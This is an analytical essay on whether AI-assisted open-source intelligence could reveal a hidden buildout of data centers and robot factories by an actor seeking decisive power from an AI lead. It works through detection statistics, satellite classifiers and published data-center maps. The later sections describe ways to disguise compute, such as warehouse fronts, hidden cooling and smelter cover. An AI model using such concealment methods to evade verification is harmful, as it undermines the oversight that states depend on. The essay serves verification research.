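# Whether AI-assisted open-source intelligence makes it harder to convert an AI lead into power in secret

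## What a hidden buildout is, and the argument that AI will expose it

The office that oversees the American intelligence agencies, ODNI (2024), defines open-source intelligence (OSINT) as intelligence "derived exclusively from publicly or commercially available information". Anyone can lawfully obtain or buy this information, which includes commercial satellite images, ship positions, customs records, building permits and social media posts, but not intercepted phone calls. Analysts have always had more of this material than they could look through, and AI helps them get through more of it. Mulligan (2026), in *Espionage in Our AI Future*, expects AI to make technical collection cheap and accessible, but also to flood the world with disinformation and noise.

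Both effects bear on the worry that an AI lead, meaning AI systems more capable than any rival's, could settle who runs the world. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) collects statements from people who think it could. Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, has written that a temporary lead could become a durable advantage. The writer Leopold Aschenbrenner thinks a lead of only months could be decisive if AI progress suddenly speeds up.

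A lead in AI software has to be converted into economic or military power before it affects armies or markets. Covert conversion means doing this in secret. The hidden buildout is the physical part of covert conversion, and consists of the data centers, power supply, factories and weapons production that the builder conceals. The leader is the state or company with the AI lead. The trailing actors are the states, firms and researchers behind it who want to know what it is doing. They have good-enough AI, meaning AI that is behind the frontier but can still do the search and analysis they need.

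A leader need not hide. Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) describes how a country with more than half of world output might pull away from everyone else by growing faster, in the open and without breaking any international norm. It calls this less likely for a single company, but "strikingly plausible". The reason to hide is the fear that somebody will intervene. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) argues that states will sabotage any rival project that looks like a bid for dominance, a standoff it calls Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. It also gives the plainest version of the claim at issue, that a crash programme for superintelligence in an American desert compound would be "easily observed by satellite" and that satellite images would easily reveal undeclared data centers. It gives no measurement for either statement.

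### The running case

Suppose a leader secretly builds a factory that makes robots, a data center with 100,000 H100-equivalents of computing capacity, and the power supply to run the data center. One H100-equivalent is the capacity of one Nvidia H100, a data-center chip from 2022.

Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser (2026), in *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?*, estimate that 100,000 H100s draw about 70 megawatts (MW), or about 150 MW with the rest of the servers and the network switches included. Two other estimates are lower. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, estimate about 10 MW per 10,000 chips, which scales to 100 MW. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, estimate that 5,000 H100s draw about 6 MW, roughly as much as 5,500 American homes, which scales to 120 MW. At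 that ratio, a hidden data center drawing 150 MW would use as much electricity as nearly 140,000 homes.

The roughly 100,000 chips in the running case are a lot for one site, but only half of one percent of the world total of 20.2 million frontier AI chips that Koopmanschap and Barten use. They think outsiders cannot account for about a million chips, ten times what the leader needs. Small firms that never had a reason to publish anything probably hold most of those, but the number is large enough that the leader's chips could be among them. A leader with larger ambitions would need many times more chips and should be easier to detect.

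The robot factory matters because robots could build factories that build more robots, the process described in *The Industrial Explosion* (Davidson and Hadshar, 2025). The world's stock of robots last took six years to double. Davidson and Hadshar tentatively guess that, with today's physical technology and abundant AI labour, self-replicating robots could double in about one year. *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (AI Frontiers) points out that a humanoid robot uses parts much like a car's, such as metal, motors, batteries, electronics and sensors. From the outside, a robot factory could therefore pass for a car-parts plant, with the same suppliers and lorries. The power and chip figures above thus provide a good deal of information about the data center, some about its power supply, and almost none about whether anyone would identify the factory.

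### What leaves traces and what does not

A signature is a trace that lets an observer tell an activity apart from its surroundings. Data centers have cooling equipment and heavy power connections. Power plants and substations are easy to recognize. Factories need land, workers and a steady flow of materials, and weapons production also requires storage sites and tests. These facilities are often easiest to see during construction.

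Cyber operations, research and persuasion leave far less physical evidence than manufacturing does. Of the superweapons that Hendrycks and colleagues imagine, next-generation drones would have to be built in factories, but a cyberweapon that could wreck a rival's infrastructure is code. Such work can run on servers already in open use, and a server planning a cyberattack looks the same from orbit as one answering customer emails. Research can also come as a surprise. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) cites the Chinese company DeepSeek, whose R1 model of January 2025 needed much less infrastructure than its American counterparts and caught senior US policymakers off guard.

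The argument about exposure applies only to conversion that needs buildings, and how much that leaves out is disputed. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) describes a view, drawn from the scholars Ding and Dafoe, that military strength depends mainly on having large numbers of the most important weapons, such as drones. If that view is right, conversion requires mass production, which is visible. Davidson and Hadshar add that a developer can run millions of copies of a new AI system at once, whereas building millions of even a perfect humanoid robot would take years. If Aschenbrenner is right instead, and a few months' lead yields a weapon that works in small numbers, the leader may finish converting its lead before there is much to photograph.

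In an intermediate case, AI raises the output of existing factories. Davidson and Hadshar expect the first industrial gains to come from AI that directs human workers, for instance through phones with cameras and microphones, and guess that this could raise physical output about tenfold. Much of that increase could happen without new buildings that would appear in satellite images. But a plant that ships ten times as much has to take in far more material, which might show up in trade records.

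### Noticing, identifying, attributing, knowing the purpose

When people say a satellite "found" a secret site, they may mean any of four things. Noticing is detecting that something is there, such as a large new building with a 150 MW power connection. Identifying is establishing that it is an AI data center. Attributing is establishing who owns or controls it. The fourth is knowing what the owner wants it for.

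At least if the leader has not disguised it or split it up, the site in the running case is easier to notice than to identify, because other facilities look similar. Koopmanschap and Barten cite US government figures for 137 American cryptocurrency mines, some as large as 500 MW, and mines draw the same flat, round-the-clock load as AI chips. Ordinary data centers can also be mistaken for AI ones. Scher and Thiergart noted in 2024 that AI accounted for less than a fifth of data center power use, and thought a state could fairly easily hide the difference in cooling equipment. Teague and colleagues point out that an underwater data center would hum at 100 or 120 hertz, as do ships' generators, wind farms and pumping stations. They conclude that "detection is not the same as attribution", but a listener who hears the hum would first have to work out that it comes from a data center.

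For most AI chips, the public record identifies the owner but not the location, so analysts can attribute chips to a company before they notice the facility that holds them. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, the research group Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier chips to the company that owns them, but the facilities it has located hold only 15% of the total.

A trailing actor most needs to know what a buildout is for, because purpose separates covert conversion from ordinary business, and photographs don't show it. In a hypothetical from AI Frontiers, the United States sees China stockpiling high-end chips and concludes that China is surging ahead, when the chips are for a nationwide cloud service. Hendrycks and colleagues see the same danger and want inspections, so that states do not sabotage data centers that only serve consumers. Secrecy is some evidence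 of a covert purpose, though companies also keep secrets from competitors. Teague and colleagues observe that the more aggressively a state blocks observation, the more suspicion it attracts, and the owner of a disguised 150 MW site would have to explain the disguise.

### Why most alarms can be false when the detector is good

Three numbers describe any search. The detection rate is the share of real targets that the search flags. The false-alarm rate is the share of innocent cases that it flags. The base rate is the share of all cases searched that are real targets.

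Mulligan offers an everyday example. Nearly everyone who drops a paper cup in the street is littering, but occasionally the cup holds a message that a spy is leaving for an agent. Suppose 10,000 cups are dropped in a city in one day and one of them is the spy's. A camera system that flags 90% of real message drops and 1% of ordinary litter will probably flag the spy's cup, along with about 100 others, so the chance that any given flagged cup is the spy's is a little under 1%. A flag is 90 times as likely for the spy's cup as for litter (this is the likelihood ratio of the evidence), and it raises the chance from one in 10,000 to nearly one in 100. The chance is still small because the base rate of message drops is so low.

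Mulligan proposes narrowing the search. A security service cannot investigate every dropped cup, but it can investigate those dropped by suspected intelligence officers. Similarly, a trailing actor that searches a whole country for suspicious roofs will mostly find warehouses. It will do better if it first limits the search to sites near new high-voltage lines.

### The argument in five premises

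Stated in full, the argument that AI-assisted OSINT will expose a hidden buildout needs five things to be true.

| Premise | Sections that test it |
|---|---|
| 1. Conversion at scale leaves signatures. | How small or disguised a facility can be and still be found |
| 2. Trailing actors can obtain the data that record them. | Ship tracking, trade records and the accounting of AI chips; How a leader can cut off the data |
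| 3. Good-enough AI can pick the signatures out. | How machine learning searches satellite images; What language models can learn from online traces; Combining weak evidence from many sources |
| 4. The leader's better AI cannot suppress or fake them at an acceptable cost. | How a leader can deceive analysts and their models; Whether better AI helps the side that hides or the side that searches |
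| 5. The warning comes in time and is believed. | Whether a warning comes in time and is believed |
| All five together | What the evidence supports |

The argument needs all five premises, so it is less likely to hold than any one of them. If each premise had an 80% chance of being true, independently of the others, all five would hold about one time in three. But the premises are not independent, because a leader that can falsify data at will (premise 4) also spoils the data that premises 2 and 3 rely on. In the argument's favor, the leader has to hide the chips, the power and the factory at once, and one bad slip may draw attention to the rest.

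A satellite imagery specialist interviewed for *Signals in the Noise* (2026) gives some support for premise 2, saying that commercial images and chip procurement announcements make it possible to track the construction of very large data centers. This support is only partial, because the firms behind such projects mostly want customers and investors to know about them, and a leader hiding its buildout will not announce its purchases.

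People who design treaty verification trust open sources less. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) treats hidden data centers as a problem that any AI agreement must solve, but it classes satellite images and open-source information among the "less robust" supplements, behind whistleblowers, staff interviews and national intelligence work. Its standard is high because the goal is for states to be confident that nobody is cheating. Weaker evidence can be enough for a trailing actor who needs only grounds for suspicion.

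Premise 4 covers denial, which keeps true evidence from the observer, and deception, which supplies false evidence. This is the premise the AI lead itself threatens. A RAND report, summarized in MIT SSP's *How Artificial Intelligence Could Reshape Four Essential Competitions in Future Warfare*, lists hiding versus finding as one of four military contests AI could change. Scher and Thiergart point out that the most demanding security plans assume an attacker with about 1,000 people and up to a billion dollars, while a top state operation with expert-level AI might be more like 100,000 experts. They add that AI could also strengthen verification, but they think it is "likely futile" to design safeguards against superintelligence now.

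Much then depends on what "at an acceptable cost" means. Hendrycks and colleagues estimate that a data center deep underground takes three to five times as long to build as a normal one. Teague and colleagues think the seabed would suit only a state that accepts large costs and delays. If those were the only options, a search could hurt the leader even if it found nothing, because rivals would catch up during the extra years of building. But Teague and colleagues also name a much cheaper option, putting the chips in what looks like an ordinary industrial building. Koopmanschap and Barten judge that hiding 100,000 H100-equivalents would be difficult but cannot be ruled out.

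Premise 5 is about timing. AI Frontiers, in its critique of deterrence, argues that AI progress comes in spurts too quick for the monitoring that Hendrycks and colleagues propose. A factory buildout leaves more time for detection than software progress does, but not unlimited time. If the number of robots can double in a year, a warning that arrives two years late comes when there are four times as many.

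## How machine learning searches satellite images

Commercial satellites photograph millions of square kilometres in high resolution every day, and a human analyst can review only about 100 of them. These figures come from *Thermal Satellite Imagery for the Detection and Monitoring of Nuclear Weapons* (2024), a page on work at Stanford's institute for human-centered AI. Unless software screened the images first, nobody would ever see most pictures of a hidden factory. AI is good enough to do this screening (premise 3) only if it rarely raises a false alarm, because a large country has millions of places that are not the target.

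### From tiles to a list of candidates

Marcum, Davis and colleagues (2017), in *Rapid broad area search and detection of Chinese surface-to-air missile sites*, used a simple form of the procedure to search the coast of southeastern China for these sites. The sites were easy to describe because they typically have four to six launch pads in a ring around a command post, and the ones they looked for were less than about 250 metres across.

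The researchers took satellite images in which one pixel covers about a metre and cut them into squares 256 metres on a side. Neighbouring squares overlapped by three quarters, so a site on the edge of one square lay near the middle of another. This produced 19.7 million squares covering about 88,640 square kilometres of land.

A neural network then scored every square for its resemblance to a missile site. It had already learned to recognize shapes from 1.2 million photographs taken on the ground. The researchers retrained it on 94 Chinese missile sites outside the search area and 376 squares of land 5 km from those sites. Because there were only 94 pictures of missile sites, they flipped, rotated and shifted each one and added black-and-white copies until they had almost 900,000.

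They kept only the squares that the network scored at 99% or more, which left 9,278. Several squares often showed the same spot, so a clustering program merged them into 2,079 candidates. These covered about 136 square kilometres, or 0.15% of the land.

People then reviewed the network's candidates one at a time on a web page, pressing a key to accept or reject each. Four novices took 42 minutes on average. Three students with about 700 hours of experience each had taken 57 hours to search the same area by eye. The novices found 86% of the real sites and the experienced students 85%, and in both groups about 95% of the reported sites were real. The network saved a great deal of labour and let beginners match experienced searchers, but it did not make the search more accurate. The 42 minutes exclude computing time, which was about 23 hours to train the network and 13 to run it.

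The area held 16 sites, two of which were missing from the public list the researchers started with. The network gave one of the 16 a score of 99.999%, but the clustering program discarded it as a stray because no neighbouring square had scored high, so no reviewer saw it.

According to *Satellite Imagery Multiscale Rapid Detection with Windowed Networks* (2018), cutting an area into squares works for objects of a single size, hundreds of metres across. Large factories and data centers are about that size. Lorries are much smaller, so finding them requires smaller squares, and each halving of a square's side quadruples the number of squares.

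### Comparing dates and aiming the sharp cameras

A robot factory has no standard shape, so a searcher might instead look for places that have changed. Change-detection software compares a new image with older ones of the same place and flags the differences. Ollie Ballinger of University College London says in Photonics Focus' *Satellite warriors* that this suits machine learning because most satellites pass over a place at the same time of day and from the same angle. Ballinger maps war damage by comparing recent radar images with a year of images from before the war. Construction shows up in the same way. In early 2023, AI analysis of images from the satellite company BlackSky revealed land clearance and rapid building at a Chinese naval base in Cambodia.

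The leader's site in the running case would change from field to bare earth to steel frame to roof, and a searcher who missed it the first time could go back through archived images. But nearly all new construction has an ordinary purpose, and a fast-growing country has an enormous amount of it.

Sharp images cost more than coarse ones, so analysts use the coarse ones to decide where to point the sharp cameras, a practice they call tipping and cueing. BlackSky, for example, monitors public heat data from American government satellites and automatically directs its own satellites to take more detailed pictures when a hot spot suggests combat. Satellites may start to do some of this sorting themselves in orbit. *In a First For Science, A Satellite Has Identified What It's Seeing* (Nield, 2026) contrasts the first satellite to do this with the standard approach, in which satellites send huge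 batches of pictures to the ground for people and algorithms to sift.

Different sensors answer different questions about a site:

| Sensor | What it records | What it adds |
|---|---|---|
| Optical | Reflected sunlight | Shape, layout and vehicles, but only by day and without cloud |
| Radar | Echoes of the satellite's own radio signal | Objects and changes at night and through cloud or thin tree cover |
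| Thermal | Heat | Whether a plant is running |

Radar was useful on a cloudy morning in February 2022, when Jeffrey Lewis, an arms control researcher at the Middlebury Institute, saw in radar images that Russian armoured vehicles near the Ukrainian border had left their parking places and lined up on the road. Lewis and his colleagues told reporters that an invasion was a day or two away, but the reporters thought the image looked blurry and could not use it.

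To show what thermal images add, Scott Herman of the satellite company Maxar gives the example of a steelworks where an ordinary image shows eight blast furnaces and a thermal image shows that three are on. The first commercial satellite to take sharp thermal images was launched in 2023. Such images should reveal more about the data center in the running case than about the robot factory. Chips turn almost all their electricity into heat, so a 150 MW data center has to get rid of about 150 MW of heat, while a robot assembly plant probably runs much cooler.

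None of these sensors shows what happens under a roof. "We don't ever see a nuclear weapon or missile," Lewis says. Analysts see a factory get bigger and infer that it is making more of something. In the previous section's terms, satellite images are good for noticing, sometimes good enough for identifying, and poor evidence of purpose.

### Nine million tiles and ten sites

A country of nine million square kilometres, a little smaller than China or the United States, might contain ten hidden sites. If analysts divided it into tiles of one square kilometre, a detector with a 90% detection rate and a 0.1% false-alarm rate would flag nine of the ten sites and about 9,000 tiles that contain no site. A second check that rejected 99% of the false alarms and kept 90% of the real finds would leave about eight sites and 90 false alarms.

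| Stage | Real sites left | Innocent tiles left | Chance that a given tile is real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the search | 10 | 9,000,000 | 1 in 900,000 |
| After the detector | 9 | about 9,000 | about 1 in 1,000 |
| After the second check | about 8 | about 90 | about 1 in 12 |

Raising the detection rate from 90% to 99% finds about one more site but does not remove the 9,000 false alarms. The second check takes most of the work. If an analyst needs half an hour per candidate to look at older images, trace the power lines and find out who owns the land, then 9,000 candidates take 4,500 hours, more than two years of work for one person, and 98 candidates take about 50 hours. If the search runs every month, many of the false alarms come back every month too. AI helps chiefly by making the second check quick enough to run on every candidate.

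The arithmetic holds only if the second check doesn't repeat the detector's mistakes. If a warehouse looks like a data center in one picture, another program examining the same picture is likely to misclassify it too. The second check therefore needs new evidence, such as a sharper image, a thermal image or a picture from two years earlier.

*Broad Area Search and Detection of Surface-to-Air Missile Sites* (Cannaday, Davis and colleagues, 2020) tested a second check on the same stretch of coast as the earlier missile-site study. Two of its five researchers had worked on both. According to the paper, even a detector that is right 99% of the time, running over small overlapping squares, makes 88,000 errors in 10,000 square kilometres. A newer network cut the 2017 list from about 2,100 candidates to 354 and kept all 16 missile sites. Other networks then searched images of those 354 places, at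 twice the resolution, for launch pads, missiles and launch vehicles. The best version that kept all 16 sites cut the false alarms from 338 to 39. A stricter version cut them to 11 but missed one site.

These second checks rejected 88% and 97% of the false alarms, so the 99% in the worked example is optimistic but not absurd. However, the study area was only about 90,000 square kilometres, a hundredth the size of the imaginary country. At the same density, a search of the whole country would leave 1,100 to 3,900 false alarms instead of 90. Deserts and forests would probably produce fewer than a crowded coast does. But Cannaday and colleagues tried more than 200 combinations of methods and scored them on the same 16 sites, so some of the improvement is probably luck.

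Real targets were also far more common on the coast, which had about one missile site per 5,500 square kilometres, compared with one hidden site per 900,000 in the worked example. Limiting the search to land near heavy power lines would improve these odds. If that land is a tenth of the country, and the leader does not generate its own power, this may eliminate nine tenths of the false alarms.

Each check also wrongly rules out some real sites. If there are ten hidden sites, a searcher can miss two and still find most of them. If the leader has only one, there is an 81% chance that it is still on the list after both checks, along with about 90 innocent places.

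### Targets with few examples

Ninety-four training examples were enough in 2017 because Chinese missile sites look alike. Marcum and colleagues also trained the same kind of network on 2,209 sites from around the world, more than 20 times as many. This network was right about 96.5% of the time on worldwide test images, while the one trained on Chinese sites was right 98.2% of the time on Chinese images. The researchers attribute the difference to the greater variety of the worldwide set. Bomb craters, trees, building materials and local habits all change how a site looks, and a network has to learn each variant.

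It is harder to train a model to find a hidden robot factory than a missile site, because there are no labelled pictures of one and its builder can choose how it looks. Cannaday and colleagues had only 101 missile sites to train on, but those sites contained thousands of launch pads and vehicles, so they trained on these parts. A model could also be trained on parts of a factory, such as loading docks, substations and cooling units, since pictures of those are plentiful. That would make factories easier to notice but do little to show which one is the robot factory, because almost any business could have a loading dock, whereas a launch pad with a missile on it belongs to a missile site.

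Nuclear sites are the closest studied example of a rare target that its owner wants to hide. Stanford HAI describes their visual signatures as subtle, deliberately obscured and different at every facility. Software had long been able to pick out simple objects like ships, aircraft and railcars, but as of 2024 it could not tell whether a nuclear site was making weapons. In a Stanford project, imagery analysts and student researchers compared new thermal images with ordinary ones and with other open sources, and concluded that a previously dormant North Korean reactor was probably running.

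The result is impressive, and it suggests that a trailing actor could use heat images to tell whether a suspicious building has started operating. But the reactor's location was already known, so the result is no evidence that software could have found the building among nine million tiles.

### Automated analysis in 2026

The technology for detecting changes and tracking objects such as ships and vehicles is now mature, according to *Sensing the Threat* (Pierson 2026), a paper on the website of the Special Competitive Studies Project, an American think tank. Shelby Pierson used to direct analysis at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, the US agency that studies satellite images, and writes in a personal capacity. Pierson writes that American intelligence still relies mostly on people who scan images by hand, for reasons that are more institutional than technical. Analysts are personally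 accountable for their judgments, secrecy rules keep developers away from the images they need, and procurement locks in the version of a model that was approved.

Pierson wants machines to make the first pass by default and people to judge what they find, as in the better uses of AI in radiology. The 2017 study divided the work the same way. The paper is advocacy, and its evidence that the technology works is that armed forces have used it in programmes such as Project Maven, a Pentagon effort begun in 2017 to label objects in drone video. This experience shows that the tools are useful to soldiers, but not how often they raise false alarms, which a search of a whole country depends on.

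The methods are also more mature for some tasks than for others. Newer models trained on broad datasets need fewer labelled images for each new task, but Pierson still considers the shortage of labelled data the most persistent obstacle, including images of things that look like the target but aren't. Identifying an object as a tank is often enough. Telling a T-72 from a T-90 is harder, because the model needs detailed labels that someone keeps updating as the enemy modifies and camouflages its equipment. Telling a robot factory from a car-parts plant that looks similar is also this harder kind of problem.

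If the obstacles are mostly institutional, the trailing actors who are best at searching satellite images may not be those with the largest intelligence services, because a small company has fewer rules to change.

### MizarVision

MizarVision, a Hangzhou company founded in 2021, uses AI to label objects in satellite images. It owns no satellites and relies on images taken by others. In late February 2026, as the United States prepared to attack Iran, it posted annotated images of American forces on Chinese social media. One batch, which Asia Times dates to 26 February, two days before the attack, showed F-22 fighters at Ovda air base in Israel, radar aircraft at Prince Sultan Air Base in Saudi Arabia and the positions of aircraft carrier groups. It kept posting during the war, including about the movement of missile-defence batteries in Jordan. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Chinese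 firms market Iran war intelligence ‘exposing’ U.S. forces* (2026), the company's posts listed the number and type of aircraft at several bases.

The source of the images is disputed. The company says only that it uses both Western and Chinese commercial suppliers. Hu Bo, who runs a maritime research group at Peking University, told the newsletter Pekingnology he was "100% sure" that American and European satellites had taken them. An analyst can estimate where the satellite was from an image's content and time stamp, then use public orbital data to see which satellites were there. Resolution also helps identify the source. Images used to identify aircraft at bases have pixels of about 0.3 metres and typically come from the American company Vantor, formerly Maxar. Those used to find ships have pixels of 3 to 10 metres and typically come from the American company Planet or the European Space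 Agency.

Both American companies deny supplying MizarVision. The US House Select Committee on China then calculated when four Airbus satellites could have taken the pictures. For each moment in a 48-hour window, it checked whether a satellite was in position, could point its camera at the area and had enough daylight. *Airbus Space Likely Provided Satellite Imagery of U.S. Military Assets to China* (2026) concludes that Airbus was the likely source. But the calculation shows only that Airbus satellites could have taken the pictures, and Airbus has denied the committee's claims, according to To Vima. Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, believes that MizarVision buys many images from China's Jilin satellites.

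It is also unclear whether the posts helped Iran. According to Chomsky's *MizarVision publishes AI-processed satellite imagery of U.S. military assets*, American defence intelligence officials assessed that Iran's Revolutionary Guards were using the company's data to plan strikes. Asia Times considers the causal link unresolved. When the United States imposed sanctions, the State Department's *Fact Sheet* accused MizarVision of publishing "open-source images" and another Chinese company, The Earth Eye, of providing images to Iran.

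The quality of the software matters more than any of this in the search for a hidden buildout, but there is little evidence about it. The Wall Street Journal could not independently verify MizarVision's claims. The company also says it tracked the American buildup months before the capture of Venezuela's president Nicolás Maduro, yet that operation caught Beijing off guard, and some analysts see this as a sign that Chinese firms overstate what they can do. The public accounts omit how many aircraft the software missed, how often it mislabelled one, and how much of the labelling people did.

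Even if every label was right, the task was easier than finding a secret factory. The bases' locations were already known, the aircraft stood in the open, and all F-22s look alike. Finding carriers at sea is closer to a real search, though a carrier is also easy to distinguish from the water around it. The case supports the more modest claim that a young company without its own satellites can buy images good enough to watch a superpower's known facilities, as long as someone will sell them.

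### General models as a second check

Until recently, each new kind of target needed its own trained network. General models take images and text together, so an analyst can ask in plain words whether a building has the cooling equipment of a data center. They seem ideal for a second check on targets that have no training examples, though it is unclear whether they interpret images accurately enough.

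*HumanSightBench* (2026) tests models on 2,876 visual questions, all of which people can solve. The best of eight models solved only 65.6% of them, even though one right answer in three tries counted as solving a question.

*FlowBench* (2026) provides contrary evidence from tests of spatial judgment, such as judging which of two objects is closer or counting how many lie near a given point. In real scenes, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra beat the human average in every category, scoring 85.6% on questions about nearness and counting, compared with 71.3% for people. In simulated scenes, people did better than all the base models. The comparison is rough because people and models answered different subsets of the questions, but it suggests that models are better at measurement than at some things people see at a glance.

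The size of these errors matters because the second check in the worked example lets through only one false alarm in a hundred. If a model let through ten in a hundred, about 900 false alarms would remain instead of 90. Running the model again would not help much if it misreads the same roof the same way each time.

Neither test measures skill with satellite images, so a trailing actor would have to measure its model's error rates itself, on buildings whose use it already knows. It could measure the false-alarm rate well by running the model on thousands of warehouses, car-parts plants and ordinary data centers and counting how often it wrongly called one suspicious. But it would have almost no hidden factories to test on, so it could barely measure the detection rate and would not know how strongly a search that found nothing counted as evidence that no hidden factory existed.

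## How small or disguised a facility can be and still be found

Search methods are easier to test on data centers than on hidden factories, because companies announce where many data centers are. Epoch AI's map of large AI data centers has 96 sites. Epoch AI estimates that their computers can draw 15.1 gigawatts in total, or about 157 MW per site. The leader's data center in the running case, at about 150 MW, would be close to that average.

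According to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, the map covered 46% of the world's AI computing capacity on 3 December 2026, with a 90% confidence interval of 30% to 79%. Koopmanschap and Barten's figure of 15% dates from November 2025. It is also the share the map covered, not the share it missed, according to Epoch AI's wording as quoted in 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters*.

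Neither number measures how well a search would find a site that its owner was hiding. Epoch AI prioritizes the biggest sites, has mapped mostly American ones and leaves out most of those that opened before 2024, so much of the missing half may not be hidden. But many of its leads come from company announcements, news reports and social media posts. For example, it learned from The New York Times that Amazon had data centers in Mississippi. Knowing only the county, its researchers looked for freshly cleared land in Google Earth and found likely buildings that matched an Amazon data center in Indiana. A leader hiding its buildout would try to prevent such a news report.

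Epoch AI's researchers also found Amazon and Microsoft data centers by accident while looking for a Meta one in an Ohio business park. Epoch does not report how many sites it found from images alone, which would be the most useful figure for judging whether a secret site could be found.

### From cooling fans to chips

Three features in combination distinguish a modern AI data center from a warehouse or factory: cooling equipment outside the building or on the roof, rows of backup generators, and a substation. The cooling equipment also shows roughly how much computing goes on inside, since most of the heat it removes comes from the computers. Epoch AI works out the capacity of one cooling unit from its type, its floor area and the number and diameter of its fans, using the specifications of hundreds of products. It then makes two calculations:

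Power used by the computers = capacity of one cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

Number of chips = power used by the computers ÷ (power of one chip × equipment overhead)

The cooling overhead accounts for heat from other sources, such as lights and power supplies. The equipment overhead, 1.74 for many chips, accounts for the rest of the server and the network.

At one Google building in Omaha, Nebraska, Epoch AI counted seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 metres across, and estimated a cooling capacity of 210.5 MW. The cooling water flow given in a permit converts to almost exactly the same figure. For the whole site, Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* estimates 237 MW of computing power and 199,000 H100-equivalents.

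Most estimates are less exact. The same cooling unit can run at different settings, so its true capacity may be anywhere from half to twice what the model predicts. Epoch AI has not seen errors that large, and thinks that 80% of its power estimates are within a factor of 1.4 of the truth. But it adjusted the model to fit some of the data it later used to test it, so the model may do worse on an unfamiliar design. In Wisconsin, the researchers mistook air-cooled condensers for cooling towers and estimated 1.5 gigawatts for a Microsoft building that was much too small to use that much power.

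The type of chip adds more uncertainty. By Epoch AI's estimates, Amazon's site at New Carlisle, Indiana, has about 790 H100-equivalents per megawatt and the Colossus 2 site in Memphis about 1,180. A 150 MW site with unknown chips could therefore hold 118,000 or 176,000 H100-equivalents, even if its power were known exactly.

A trailing actor could tolerate errors of this size, since they would not make 100,000 H100-equivalents look like 10,000. Buildings without visible cooling are a more serious problem. Amazon's standard data center has no obvious fans outside but can house tens of thousands of its Trainium chips. Epoch AI expects this design to become less practical as chips get hotter, but a leader that wanted to avoid attention might use it anyway.

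### Down the ladder from 100,000 chips to 100

Koopmanschap and Barten examine how the visible evidence of a data center changes as it shrinks. The table uses their work for facilities of 10,000 H100-equivalents and below, and its top row scales up their power figure.

| H100-equivalents | Power, day and night | Typical cooling | What it could be mistaken for |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | About 100 MW | Many cooling towers or long rows of chillers | A smelter, a large cryptocurrency mine, an ordinary data center |
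| 10,000 | About 10 MW | Tall cooling towers on the ground, or large water-cooled chillers | A paper mill, a chemical plant, a large hospital or university campus |
| 1,000 | About 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers on the roof or beside the building | A hotel, a supermarket, a mid-size office |
| 100 | About 100 kilowatts | Ordinary air-conditioning units | Almost any business with refrigerators or telecoms equipment |

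At 10,000, the cooling equipment is large for the building. The computers fit into about 2,000 square metres, but cooling towers are mostly found on far larger buildings. In the United States, 43% of commercial buildings above 18,500 square metres have one, compared with 3% of the rest. A small building with a row of tall towers is therefore unusual. But in a country with five million commercial buildings, nearly all of them small, about 150,000 small ones would have a cooling tower. Many of those towers would be compact rooftop models, which look different from tall ground-level towers in a sharp image.

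At 1,000, the mismatch disappears, because hospitals and hotels use the same chillers. At 100, the whole data center fits into a 12-metre container and uses a type of air-conditioning unit found on 43% of American commercial buildings. Electricity records also become less useful as facilities get smaller. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centers above 10 megawatts worldwide, but 10,000 to 30,000 above 100 kilowatts. Millions of other American businesses use about as much power as the smallest data centers.

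Better chips let the leader fit the same computing capacity into a smaller facility, which is harder for satellites to find because they detect buildings and heat, not calculations. Epoch AI projects that Google's Omaha site will have 904,000 H100-equivalents on 395 MW by late 2028. That is almost 2,300 per megawatt, up from about 840 now. At that ratio, the data center in the running example would need about 44 MW instead of 150, and a 10 MW site could hold 23,000 H100-equivalents.

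### What one classifier test can bear

Koopmanschap and Barten put the limit of reliable satellite detection at about 10 MW. They base this on a single test, Joshua Clymer's *Data Center Classifier* (2025). The classifier recognized every data center above 10 MW in its sample but missed all four below 10 MW, which were 0.5, 0.5, 1.2 and 3.2 MW.

This is little evidence for a general limit. Koopmanschap and Barten do not report how many large sites the classifier recognized, and a perfect score means little without that number. If there were ten, a classifier with a true detection rate of only 74% would find all of them about one time in twenty. If there were fifty, a classifier with a 94% rate would find them all about as often. The four misses are also inconclusive, because a classifier that found half of all small sites would miss four in a row one time in sixteen.

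The test also doesn't show exactly where the limit is. The largest site the classifier missed drew 3.2 MW, and the sample had nothing between that and 10 MW, so detection might start to fail anywhere in that range. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that the number rests on one analysis and that more effort might reveal smaller sites.

They also report no false-alarm rate, and even a rate of 1% would produce 50,000 false alarms among five million commercial buildings. The test therefore shows that software can recognize large data centers by how they look, but not that a searcher could pick one out of a national list of buildings.

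The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*, written by a trained imagery analyst who worked on Epoch AI's map, gives reasons to doubt the second point. According to the study, automatic detection of data centers is still mostly conceptual, and even very large ones may look too generic to identify for anyone who does not already know where they are.

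### Ordinary buildings, mines and the seabed

All of these limits apply to owners who don't try to hide their facilities. The easiest disguise, according to Teague and colleagues, is an ordinary industrial building. Its construction attracts little attention, its equipment arrives in ordinary shipments, and nobody wonders why people go to work there. According to the Federation of American Scientists' study, a large building with only lorries and loading areas around its edges is probably a warehouse. A leader could exploit this rule of thumb by adding loading bays to a data center and keeping the cooling equipment out of sight.

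The building would still need 150 MW of power and a way to get rid of the heat. The best cover would therefore be a business with a good reason for both, such as a smelter or a chemical plant. An analyst would expect to see a substation and cooling towers there, but they would be very hard to explain at an empty-looking warehouse.

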